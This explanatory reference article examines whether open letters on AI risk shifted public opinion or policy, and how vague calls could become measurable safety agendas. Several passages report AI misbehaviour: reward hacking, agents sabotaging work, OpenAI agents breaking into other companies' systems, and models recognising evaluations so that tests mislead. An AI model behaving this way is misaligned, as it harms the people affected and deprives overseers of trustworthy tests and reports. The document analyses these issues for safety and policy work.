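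*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that ChatGPT explains the rise in interest, investment and concern more simply than talk of extinction does. That seems right for the start of the rise, though the letters may have added to it. Extinction never dominated the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) compared coverage of AI's harms by region and found that existential threats had their largest share, 9%, in Europe and the Middle East.

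The letters seem to have prompted few people to search for more information. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reported that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Search data usually show interest relative to the highest point in the period, so a large peak in 2025 could make a smaller one in 2023 almost invisible. Even so, the coverage evidently drew more people to the subject of regulation than the letters had.

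### Did people become more worried?

The research organisation Rethink Priorities happened to poll Americans in April 2023, before the Center for AI Safety's statement, and again on 2 and 3 June, a few days after it. Both polls asked people how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI. The share who answered "not at all" fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. A randomly chosen person from the June poll had a 52% chance of being more worried than one from the April poll, where 50% would mean no change.

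In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) found a much larger change over a longer period. In February 2022, 7% of Britons named robots or AI among the most likely causes of human extinction. By mid-2023, 17% did, and AI was the only cause on the list to have risen. This is compatible with Rethink Priorities' result if worry grew mainly in the months when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, and not much in the week of the statement. However, the two polls were done in different countries and asked different questions. Rethink Priorities also ran its first poll after the pause letter, so it can't show how that letter affected opinion.

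People can also agree with a letter without having been persuaded by it. In the June poll, 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence and 26% disagreed, but they had not been asked about it before it was published, so the poll doesn't show whether it changed their minds. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of about 28 surveys, found that most people agreed with the sentence but fewer than 1% considered AI the most important political issue. A politician who looked only at the level of agreement would greatly overestimate how many votes depended on the issue.

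Asking people whether they agree with such a general sentence is also a poor way to detect changes in opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a discussion at Harvard of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They had chosen to attend and were unusually worried to begin with. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but the share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, a difference of about three people.

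### What happens when a poll mentions the letter?

An experiment can separate a letter's effect from that of other news, because all the participants are exposed to the same events. YouGov ran a small one on the pause letter. It had first polled 20,810 American adults on 3 April (YouGov 2023). In that poll, YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether they supported a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". Critics suspected that the introduction had influenced the answers.

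YouGov asked another 1,000 people a few days later and randomly gave each of them one of three versions of the question. One didn't mention the letter, another repeated the original wording, and the last added a sentence from the letter's critics. Support was 57% without the letter and 61% with the original wording. With roughly 330 people in each group, a gap of up to seven or eight points could easily arise by chance, so the experiment could detect a large effect but not a small one. The original wording had drawn 69% support in the first poll, which suggests the sample and the earlier questions mattered at least as much as the letter.

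Other pollsters worded their questions about a pause differently that April. Rethink Priorities mentioned only that "some" technology leaders had signed and added that others disagreed. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, asked 300 people about something much closer to the letter's request. AI Impacts also lists a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, about a legally enforced pause.

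| Poll, 2023 | What people were asked about | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | Six-month pause on some AI development, letter mentioned | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, second poll | Same wording | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, second poll | Letter and critics mentioned | 60% | 20% |
| YouGov, second poll | Letter not mentioned | 57% | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities | Pause on some AI research, leaders on both sides mentioned | 51% | 25% |
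| AI Policy Institute | Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Labs to stop training systems beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | 24% yes, 37% maybe | 39% no |

Support tends to be lower when the proposal is more specific, as the coalition explanation would predict. But the samples also differ, and only the last poll offered "maybe" as an answer, which probably attracted many people who would otherwise have said they somewhat supported a pause. None of these polls randomly assigned people to a vague or a specific request, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from how specific the proposal was.

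The Existential Risk Observatory then showed its participants a news item about AI risk, such as a CNN interview with Stuart Russell about the pause, and asked again. The average share who said yes rose from 24% to 39%, although it fell among those who saw a Fox News item. There was no control group, and people who answer the same question twice within minutes may guess what the researchers hope to find. A commenter pointed out that the survey platform's users are unusually liberal and educated. The study shows that opinions about a pause were easy to change for a few minutes, which is a reason to doubt that any of the percentages in the table were firm.

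### Do people follow experts who agree?

Organisers often hope that a long list of experts will persuade the public. Climate research offers some of the best tests of this idea. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues told some of their 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Those participants then estimated the scientific consensus more accurately and became slightly more convinced and worried, but their support for public action did not change.

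An AI letter would probably persuade fewer people than that message did. Readers learn how many experts signed but not how many declined, and researchers disagree far more about extinction from AI than climate scientists do about the cause of warming. Who signs may also matter. *Two-thirds of the Public Want to Pause Development of AI* (Wodecki, 2023) reports a Sortlist survey in six countries in which 25% of respondents trusted the pause letter more because Musk had signed it. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many trusted the letter less for the same reason.

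Scientists who take sides in public may also lose trust. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), the economist Floyd Jiuyun Zhang surveyed 4,260 Americans and told some of them about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted the journal much less and were less likely to request its articles about vaccines. Biden supporters hardly trusted it more, and neither group's opinion of the candidates changed much.

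Endorsing a candidate is much more partisan than warning about a technology. A closer comparison is a 2017 experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues, *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* They showed 1,235 Americans a post by a fictional climate scientist, who reported a finding, urged action in general or argued for a particular policy. Participants found him about as credible when he called for limits on emissions from coal plants as when he only reported the finding. They found him less credible only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Which policy he named therefore mattered more than whether he named one, and signatories need not assume that a specific request will reduce the public's trust in them.

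AI researchers start with less public trust than other scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they feared unintended consequences. These views did not improve between 2024 and 2025. Opinions of AI scientists were less politically divided than opinions of climate scientists, which may protect signatories from the kind of partisan reaction that *Nature* provoked, at least until AI becomes a party issue.

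### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

When the Center for AI Safety's statement appeared, critics objected that it would draw attention away from bias, surveillance and other harms that AI was already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how to assess extreme risks, quotes a *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. Such a distraction would be a serious drawback, particularly of vague letters, because officials can discuss them without being asked to take any specific action.

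Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various kinds of damage and, in the later experiments, how likely and serious that damage would be.

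The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people considered more likely throughout. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

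These are good experiments, but they measured individuals' opinions only a few minutes after reading. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they don't show whether concern about extinction takes up regulators' time and funders' money. A survey participant can worry about two things at once, but an official can attend only so many meetings in a week. The policy record from 2023 is mixed. The British government devoted most of its November summit at Bletchley Park to the gravest risks from frontier AI, while President Biden's executive order on AI, published days earlier, also covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs.

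Extinction is a weak subject for mobilising the public, which may be a larger problem. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. They suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything they have experienced. Most of the letters addressed governments and companies, though, so this mainly affects organisers who hope for pressure from voters.

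### The 64% who want superintelligence stopped

Some organisers publish a poll alongside a letter to show that the public already agrees with it. Three days before the Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that 64% of Americans wanted companies either never to build superhuman AI or to wait for proof that it is safe and controllable. Fortune (2025) wrote that the public "generally agreed" with the letter's call. The respondents had not read the statement, so the poll does not measure the statement's effect.

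The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October, according to its full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks" and included the claim that many researchers believed it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Briefing respondents is defensible when most of them have seldom considered the subject, but it means the poll didn't measure what the public already thought that week.

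The 64% also combines two answers. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% wanted superhuman AI never to be developed, and 34% wanted it developed only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. (The Future of Life Institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) Nearly half of the 64% therefore chose something stricter than the statement, which allows for lifting the ban. Neither answer included the statement's other condition, strong public buy-in.

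When the statement came out, Max Tegmark went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", as quoted by the Future of Life Institute. He presumably subtracted from 100 the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible". But Bryson Gillette classed 16% of adults as in favour of developing superhuman AI under current conditions, including those who would leave it to normal business processes. On that reckoning, Tegmark's 95% includes about 11% of Americans who accepted current conditions and another 16% who had no clear position.

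The answers about regulation are also hard for legislators to act on, because many people must have supported more than one approach, and the approaches would lead to very different laws. The most popular was slow, heavily regulated development, with 73% in favour, and about as many people wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals. The third most popular was to regulate it like software, which companies can mostly sell without anyone's approval. Still, the poll does suggest that most Americans wanted more caution than they saw.

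### Officials who cite a letter

Politicians have often referred to the letters in public. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act replied to the pause letter with an open letter. They found parts of it alarmist but agreed with its core message, and asked for a world summit on AI. At the end of May, just after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded to reports that AI "poses an existential risk like pandemics or nuclear wars" by saying that his government was looking at this "very carefully", as quoted by YouGov. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement aloud in her annual speech to the European Parliament.

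An official who cites a letter has heard of it and found it useful to mention, but might have acted the same way without it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before von der Leyen quoted the statement. Sunak discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023, six days before the statement, which all three then signed. He announced the Bletchley summit that June. The statement may well have made the summit's subject easier to justify, but private conversations with the same executives could have been enough to prompt it.

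Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council about the red lines call in the week of its launch, and Segerie reported that nearly all of the council's members favoured regulation or red lines of some kind. But the remarks he quoted from China and France were about weapons that kill without human control. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a treaty on such weapons by 2026, as he had been doing since 2023. The United States rejected centralised global governance of AI. Most of the speakers Segerie quoted could have made the same speeches without the campaign.

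A letter can also meet with open hostility. Transformer noted that shortly before the Statement on Superintelligence, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had dismissed the existential risk of AI, and David Sacks, who led White House AI policy, had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers' reactions were still mixed in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for a slower pace and other major developers backed him. By then, officials had heard the same request from employees, economists and chief executives within ten weeks, so it would be very hard to tell which of them had persuaded anyone who did change their mind.

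Better evidence would be something like Ronald Reagan's private remark about arms control during the nuclear freeze campaign. For AI, a historian might look for internal memos that cite a letter as a reason for acting, or policy drafts that changed in the days after a letter appeared.

### Can a letter make things worse?

Zvi Mowshowitz refused to sign the pause letter but was glad at first that it existed. By October 2025 he considered that a mistake. He complained that opponents had used the letter against people who never wanted a pause, and he thought it had weakened the impact of the statement the Center for AI Safety released two months later, which he considered much better.

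The first half of this has some support. When the Statement on Superintelligence appeared, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan treated it as a "Stop AI" letter, although it did not ask anyone to stop building ordinary AI. The second half is more doubtful. The heads of the leading labs signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, Sunak replied to it, and it was read out in the European Parliament, so the pause letter does not seem to have hurt it much. Altman and others may even have found the short sentence more attractive because it was so obviously milder than a call for a pause. Mowshowitz's opponents would probably have found another way to caricature his position without the letter, though it gave them an easy one.

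A comparison meant to convey urgency may also annoy people. Rethink Priorities looked at why some Americans disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. It suggested that ranking AI beside pandemics and nuclear war might provoke a backlash, either because people cared deeply about those dangers or because they did not find the comparison credible, but it could not tell from the answers whether this was happening. Someone can also reject the comparison and remain just as worried about AI.

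Organisers may also be tiring their audience. At least four of the letters listed at the start of this reference date from July 2026 alone. *Pacing the Frontier*, the last of them, still drew a lot of attention. More than 1,100 people had signed it by the end of the first day, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, publicly objected to it within hours, according to Huxiu. But the break-ins a week earlier had made it unusually newsworthy, so a letter in a quieter month would be a better test of fatigue. Fatigue may appear sooner among the people asked to sign than among readers, since Margaret Mitchell was already declining in 2024 to sign letters she agreed with.

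## How does an agenda differ from a letter?

People judge a letter largely by who signed it. When the Future of Life Institute released its letter on AI research in January 2015, CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, announced it mainly by listing names. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), CSER's announcement, put the signatories at more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, including Stuart Russell, all three co-founders of DeepMind, and the president of the main professional society for AI. That emphasis was sensible. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, for example, is 22 words long and would carry little weight without its signatories.

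Names matter much less for an agenda than for a letter. Famous authors attract more readers, but an experiment gives the same result whoever proposed it. An agenda's value depends on whether somebody carries out the tasks and whether the results are good.

### What would count as progress?

Suppose a laboratory wants better software for catching AI agents that sabotage their work. "Improve monitoring" is a topic. This invented sentence is a criterion: "By December 2027, the monitoring team will raise the share of sabotage attempts it catches from 60% to 95%, using attempts written by outsiders, with at most one false alarm per thousand tasks." It has five features that let someone say whether the team made progress:

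- **A starting point.** The monitor catches 60% now. Without that figure, a result of 95% might be no improvement at all.
- **A measure.** The team counts the share of attempts it catches, along with false alarms.
- **A target.** It has to reach 95%.
- **A test that could fail.** Outsiders write the attempts, so the team can't choose easy ones.
- **Someone responsible.** If the result is 80%, the team has to explain why.

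The five questions about letters test only whether anyone could check that a request was carried out, whereas a progress criterion also tests whether carrying it out helped. The pause letter scored 8 out of 10 on the five questions, but every lab could have stopped training for six months without its systems becoming any safer.

### A letter with a research programme attached

The 2015 letter came out of a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January, and its signatories concluded that "there are concrete research directions that can be pursued today". The directions were in a longer article with the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, in which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) discussed subjects from AI's economic effects and the law to computer security and ways of keeping a system under human control. They cautioned that these were examples,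 not an exhaustive list.

The article is much more informative than the letter, but it mostly surveys topics. A reader could learn what to work on, but usually not what result would settle a question. This may have been reasonable in 2015, when few people worked on AI safety and the systems it was meant for did not exist.

Grants made the programme more concrete by giving particular researchers specific work to do and a funder to answer to. On 15 January, Elon Musk announced $10 million in grants for the research the letter called for, according to a report at the time by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. Musk had attended the conference and signed the letter. That summer, the Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams.

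The signatures probably didn't bring in the money, since Musk and the organisers had met at the conference before the letter came out. But the letter probably helped the grants in another way, because a young researcher applying for one could point out that nearly 7,000 people, many of them leading figures in the field, had signed the open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) by the time a magazine printed it.

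### Five problems for a cleaning robot

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané, is closer to a true agenda. The authors took the general worry that AI systems might cause harm by accident and divided it into five problems, which they illustrated with a robot that cleans offices:

- **Side effects:** the robot should not knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
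- **Reward hacking:** if the robot earns points for seeing no mess, it should not earn them by switching off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should do good work even though people can check only a little of it.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot may experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** a robot that learned its job in an office should notice that a factory floor is different.

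"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments for each problem. For scalable oversight, it suggested starting with a simple simulated task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. A learning program normally receives its score after every attempt, but here researchers would reveal it after only a random 10% of attempts and see whether the program still learned nearly as fast. If it did, they would try the same with Atari video games, and then with tasks whose goals are harder to score.

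This experiment has a baseline (learning with every score) and a measure (speed of learning), and it could produce a negative result. But "nearly as fast" is a loose target, and the authors did not make anyone responsible or set a date.

In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and four colleagues took up this problem by training programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, and the program learned to predict their choices. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did. The method matched training with the real score in some games and fell short in others. AI companies later used versions of it to train chatbots, so this part of the agenda led to products that hundreds of millions of people use.

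But the underlying problem remains, because people can judge a short clip much more easily than a long piece of research. Reward hacking is no closer to a general solution either. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) warned that reward hacking will create "increasingly serious risk" as models become more capable.

Side effects have become easier to measure. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the safety of one of its models, Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in realistic computer environments. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, monitors flagged about half as many serious cases of misbehaviour. Both comparisons have a clear baseline, but OpenAI did not say what rate would be low enough.

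Ten years on, the paper has done fairly well as an agenda, though nobody has finished the work it set out. Its readers can say which experiments people ran, which methods worked and where those methods stopped working.

### Do recent agendas set targets?

The largest recent attempt to agree on priorities is the Singapore Consensus of May 2025. *Strengthening global AI Safety* credits it to more than 100 experts from 11 countries, and Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark were on the committee that developed it. MLex's *Global AI experts chart roadmap for AI safety in Singapore-led consensus* (2025) calls the consensus a roadmap with three areas: assessing risks, developing safe systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release.

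Its organisers had a more modest aim than "roadmap" suggests. According to the official page for the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the field needs research areas that people broadly agree are valuable. Agreement among experts from rival countries helps a funder decide what to support. But the three areas are topics, so no result could show that anyone had completed "monitoring and control". In this respect the consensus is more like the 2015 research priorities than the 2016 experiments, and like a letter, it serves partly to show who agrees.

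Singapore AISI has already published a successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A new edition is a good opportunity to report which problems researchers have solved since the last one, but it can do this only for problems that came with a description of what would count as a solution.

OpenAI's plans in the summer and autumn of 2026 mix topics and targets. In September, *Building standards for the next phase of AI* said the company's first goal was to get through the next period of AI progress by building an automated AI researcher, working with it on alignment, and "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". That last aim has no clear point of completion. A week later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier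 training run that uses reinforcement learning. It described a complete safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, as only "an aspirational north star".

The monitoring rules OpenAI published that August are much more precise. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying behaviour. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the work it monitors.

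An auditor with access to the records could check all of this. However, the time limit for the first alert starts only when the system detects something, so a monitor that missed every attack would never exceed it. The company therefore also needs a target for the share of attacks the monitor detects.

### A red line with a number in it

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that list the abilities that would make them change course. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, includes conditions for halting development among the features these frameworks share. When Charbel-Raphaël Segerie defended the red lines campaign, he pointed to one condition in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). That condition shows both how far a threshold can be written as a test and how hard it is to do so.

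OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research, which it calls AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" level. In the version of 15 April 2025, a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it can fully automate AI research. Either of two signs would show this:

- The leading indicator, meant to appear early, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
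- The lagging indicator is that the model produces a new generation of models in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

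The lagging indicator has a starting point, a measure and a number, which is far more than most open letters offer, but it is hard to apply. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3, and it gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, so a normal generation should take about 20 weeks. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, announced o3 about 14 weeks later and released it after about 31 weeks. One fifth of those periods is just under three weeks or just over six, so the limit is about twice as long if the release of o3 counts rather than the announcement. The indicator also leaves "several" months undefined.

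*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique on an online forum, makes a similar complaint and adds two others. One is that the alarm comes too late, because six months at five times the normal pace is 30 months of progress, which the critique rounds up to three years. The other is that OpenAI certifies itself. Outside organisations evaluated GPT-5.5 for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity but not in self-improvement.

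The critique proposes halting when a model's "time horizon" passes two months, with an independent body making the decision. METR calculates this figure by timing skilled people on a range of tasks and finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This is easier to check than "a superhuman research-scientist agent", but two months could mean about 350 working hours or 1,460 calendar hours. If time horizons double every 3.5 months, as the critique assumes, the choice would change when a model crosses the red line by about seven months. Evaluators would also need tasks that take people months to complete, which would be slow and expensive to prepare.

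The gap matters more now than it did in 2025. OpenAI has promised to revise the framework, but it was still using the same levels in November 2026, when it rated its new model GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, approved of the company admitting this instead of avoiding the question. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on Critical-level tests for biology and cybersecurity, but its only section on tests for self-improvement is for the High level. Yet OpenAI's first goal is to build an automated AI researcher, which is close to its own description of Critical.

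### What happened when a model crossed a line?

OpenAI has already applied its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, several experts told Fortune (2026) that the company's models appeared to have reached the threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached it.

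Under the framework, OpenAI then had to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. That summer it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and continued only the Astra work that met new security requirements. On 3 September, 27 days after the determination, OpenAI released Astra and confirmed that it was Critical.

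Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether the new safeguards met "a Critical standard", which OpenAI defines. OpenAI can also change the rules. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 revision left room to release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The conditions include that OpenAI must remain more protective than the rival.

Even so, the threshold was useful because it gave outsiders a level to compare the break-ins with and a date on which to ask whether development had stopped. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" would have given them neither. We can't tell how much of the slowdown the threshold caused, because the break-ins alone would have given OpenAI good reason to improve its security.

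### How could anyone test a tool for pacing AI?

One tool of the kind the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted might be a team of inspectors who visit data centres to check that nobody is exceeding an agreed limit on training. The number of visits they need can be calculated.

Suppose there are 100 data centres, 5 of them break the limit, and inspectors choose 20 at random. They miss every violator only if all five are among the 80 they don't visit. The chance of that is

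(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32.

So they find at least one violator with a probability of about 68%. To raise this to 95% they need to inspect 45, because 44 visits give just under 95%. The numbers depend heavily on how many data centres are cheating:

| Violators among 100 data centres | Chance that 20 inspections find at least one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
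|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 95 |
| 2 | 36% | 78 |
| 5 | 68% | 45 |
| 10 | 90% | 25 |

A criterion for the tool could then be: "By July 2028, if 5 of 100 data centres break the limit, the inspectorate should have at least a 95% chance of finding at least one violator within a month." The number 5 is a political choice. If a single secret training run could be catastrophic, inspectors have to visit nearly every site, and continuous monitoring would probably make more sense than random visits.

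The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise a violation. If they recognise it only four times in five, 45 visits give about a 90% chance of catching at least one violation, instead of 95%. Officials could measure this with a drill, in which they secretly arrange breaches at five sites and see whether the inspectors find any. One success would prove little, since a team that visited only 20 sites would also succeed about two times in three. But such a team would pass eight drills in a row less than 5% of the time.

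Inspectors also need a complete list of data centres, because random visits won't find a model being trained in a building that isn't on the list. An agenda for pacing would therefore need at least two tasks, finding data centres and inspecting them, each with its own test. People discover problems like this when they try to write a criterion.

### What if people meet the target and miss the point?

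The British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. This is known as Goodhart's law, and it is usually shortened to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot. An office may normally get cleaner as the robot uses more bleach, but a robot that earns points for using bleach might pour it down the drain.

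Inspectors with a quota of 45 visits could similarly choose the sites quickest to reach. They would meet the quota, but the visits would no longer be random, so the 95% figure would not be valid.

AI safety has an unusual version of this problem, because the system being tested may also be trying to pass. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated, and the two models did about equally well on most of the company's alignment tests. Zvi Mowshowitz took this to mean that OpenAI was losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve. He may be right, but the scores alone can't settle it. OpenAI warned in the GPT-6 Astra card that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

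This is a good reason to distrust any single number, but it doesn't make a vague aim safer. A company that has promised only to "take safety seriously" can also do work that doesn't improve safety, and nobody will notice because nobody is measuring the results. It is better to choose measures that are harder to cheat. A limit on false alarms stops a monitor from reaching its target by flagging everything. Researchers can also score a system on something it can't see. In 2017 a group at DeepMind built eight small test worlds. In four of them, a program received points for one thing while a hidden score measured what the researchers wanted. Two leading learning methods of the time failed to solve the eight worlds satisfactorily.

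Evaluators can also replace a test once it has become too easy. OpenAI did this with some of its tests for harmful answers, choosing difficult cases from real conversations. But a new test has no earlier results to serve as a baseline, and OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare the new scores with those in its earlier reports. To provide a baseline, OpenAI also ran older models on the new test, which works as long as someone keeps those models.

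## How have general calls been turned into specific plans?

Organisers who leave details out of a letter often say the details will come later. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie called the red lines campaign only a first step, and Max Tegmark thought the legal wording of a superintelligence ban could wait until there was political will for one. Five of the letters have had between four months and nearly four years to lead to something more specific.

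### A policy brief three weeks after the pause letter

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023. Just three weeks later, on 12 April, the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which makes seven recommendations for governments. They cover six of the seven measures listed in the letter, with watermarking split into two recommendations, and leave out only the call for institutions to deal with economic and political disruption.

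The brief explains how several of the measures would work:

- **Audits.** Accredited outsiders would have to certify a high-risk system before release. The developer would need to show that it had reduced the risks and disclose those that remained.
- **Computing power.** A company would have to complete a risk assessment before it could use large amounts of specialised computing power. Suppliers would check who their customers were, and software built into the chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs.
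- **Liability.** Developers of general-purpose AI would be strictly liable, which means they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless.
- **Agencies.** Each country would set up an AI regulator, which would itself decide which systems were advanced enough to regulate.

The institute's only numerical target was that at least 25% of the resources of any national AI laboratories governments set up should go to safety. It gave no deadlines and admitted that six months might be too short to do everything. On the five questions, the brief would score about 6 points, while the letter scored 8. The brief describes the measures much better, but it has no equivalent of the letter's "immediately" or "at least 6 months".

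It is unclear how many signatories supported the recommendations. The brief opens with quotations from six experts, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, in which they argue for caution in general and don't mention the seven measures. More than 20,000 people had signed the letter by then, but signing it did not mean endorsing the brief.

On 30 May the Future of Life Institute (2023) wrote that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". Governments later adopted some measures like those in the brief. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. In October 2024 the EU also adopted strict liability for harm from defective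 AI products. But the European Commission had proposed both EU laws before the letter, the AI Act in 2021 and the liability rules about six months before the letter. The institute was also lobbying for the Act to cover general-purpose AI before the letter.

### From "A Right to Warn" to a California law

*A Right to Warn*, a June 2024 letter from thirteen people, asked AI companies for four promises. California turned part of that request into law with SB 53, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

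| What the signatories asked companies for | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and no financial punishment for critics | No contract or policy may stop safety staff from reporting a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to managers who can deal with it |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation | Large developers must have an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates for the person who reported and quarterly reports to directors |
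| A culture of open criticism | No requirement |
| No retaliation against people who go public after other channels fail | No protection for going public |

The protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. The danger must also be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Eight of the letter's thirteen signatories had already left their companies, so a law for current safety staff would not have helped most of them.

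In August 2024, at least two signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, publicly backed a more detailed proposal, SB 1047. This bill by Wiener was earlier and much broader than SB 53, and it also protected whistleblowers. Wiener had introduced it four months before the letter, so the signatories were supporting work already under way. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Wiener kept the whistleblower protections in SB 53 but dropped some of the most disputed parts, such as a duty to be able to shut models down.

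Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, 11 months after the letter. It would cover contractors as well as employees, protect reports to Congress, and give whistleblowers who lose their jobs a right to reinstatement and double back pay. Republicans and Democrats both sponsored it. But Congress hadn't passed any law on frontier AI by late November 2026, according to *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026).

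### A deadline without a list of red lines

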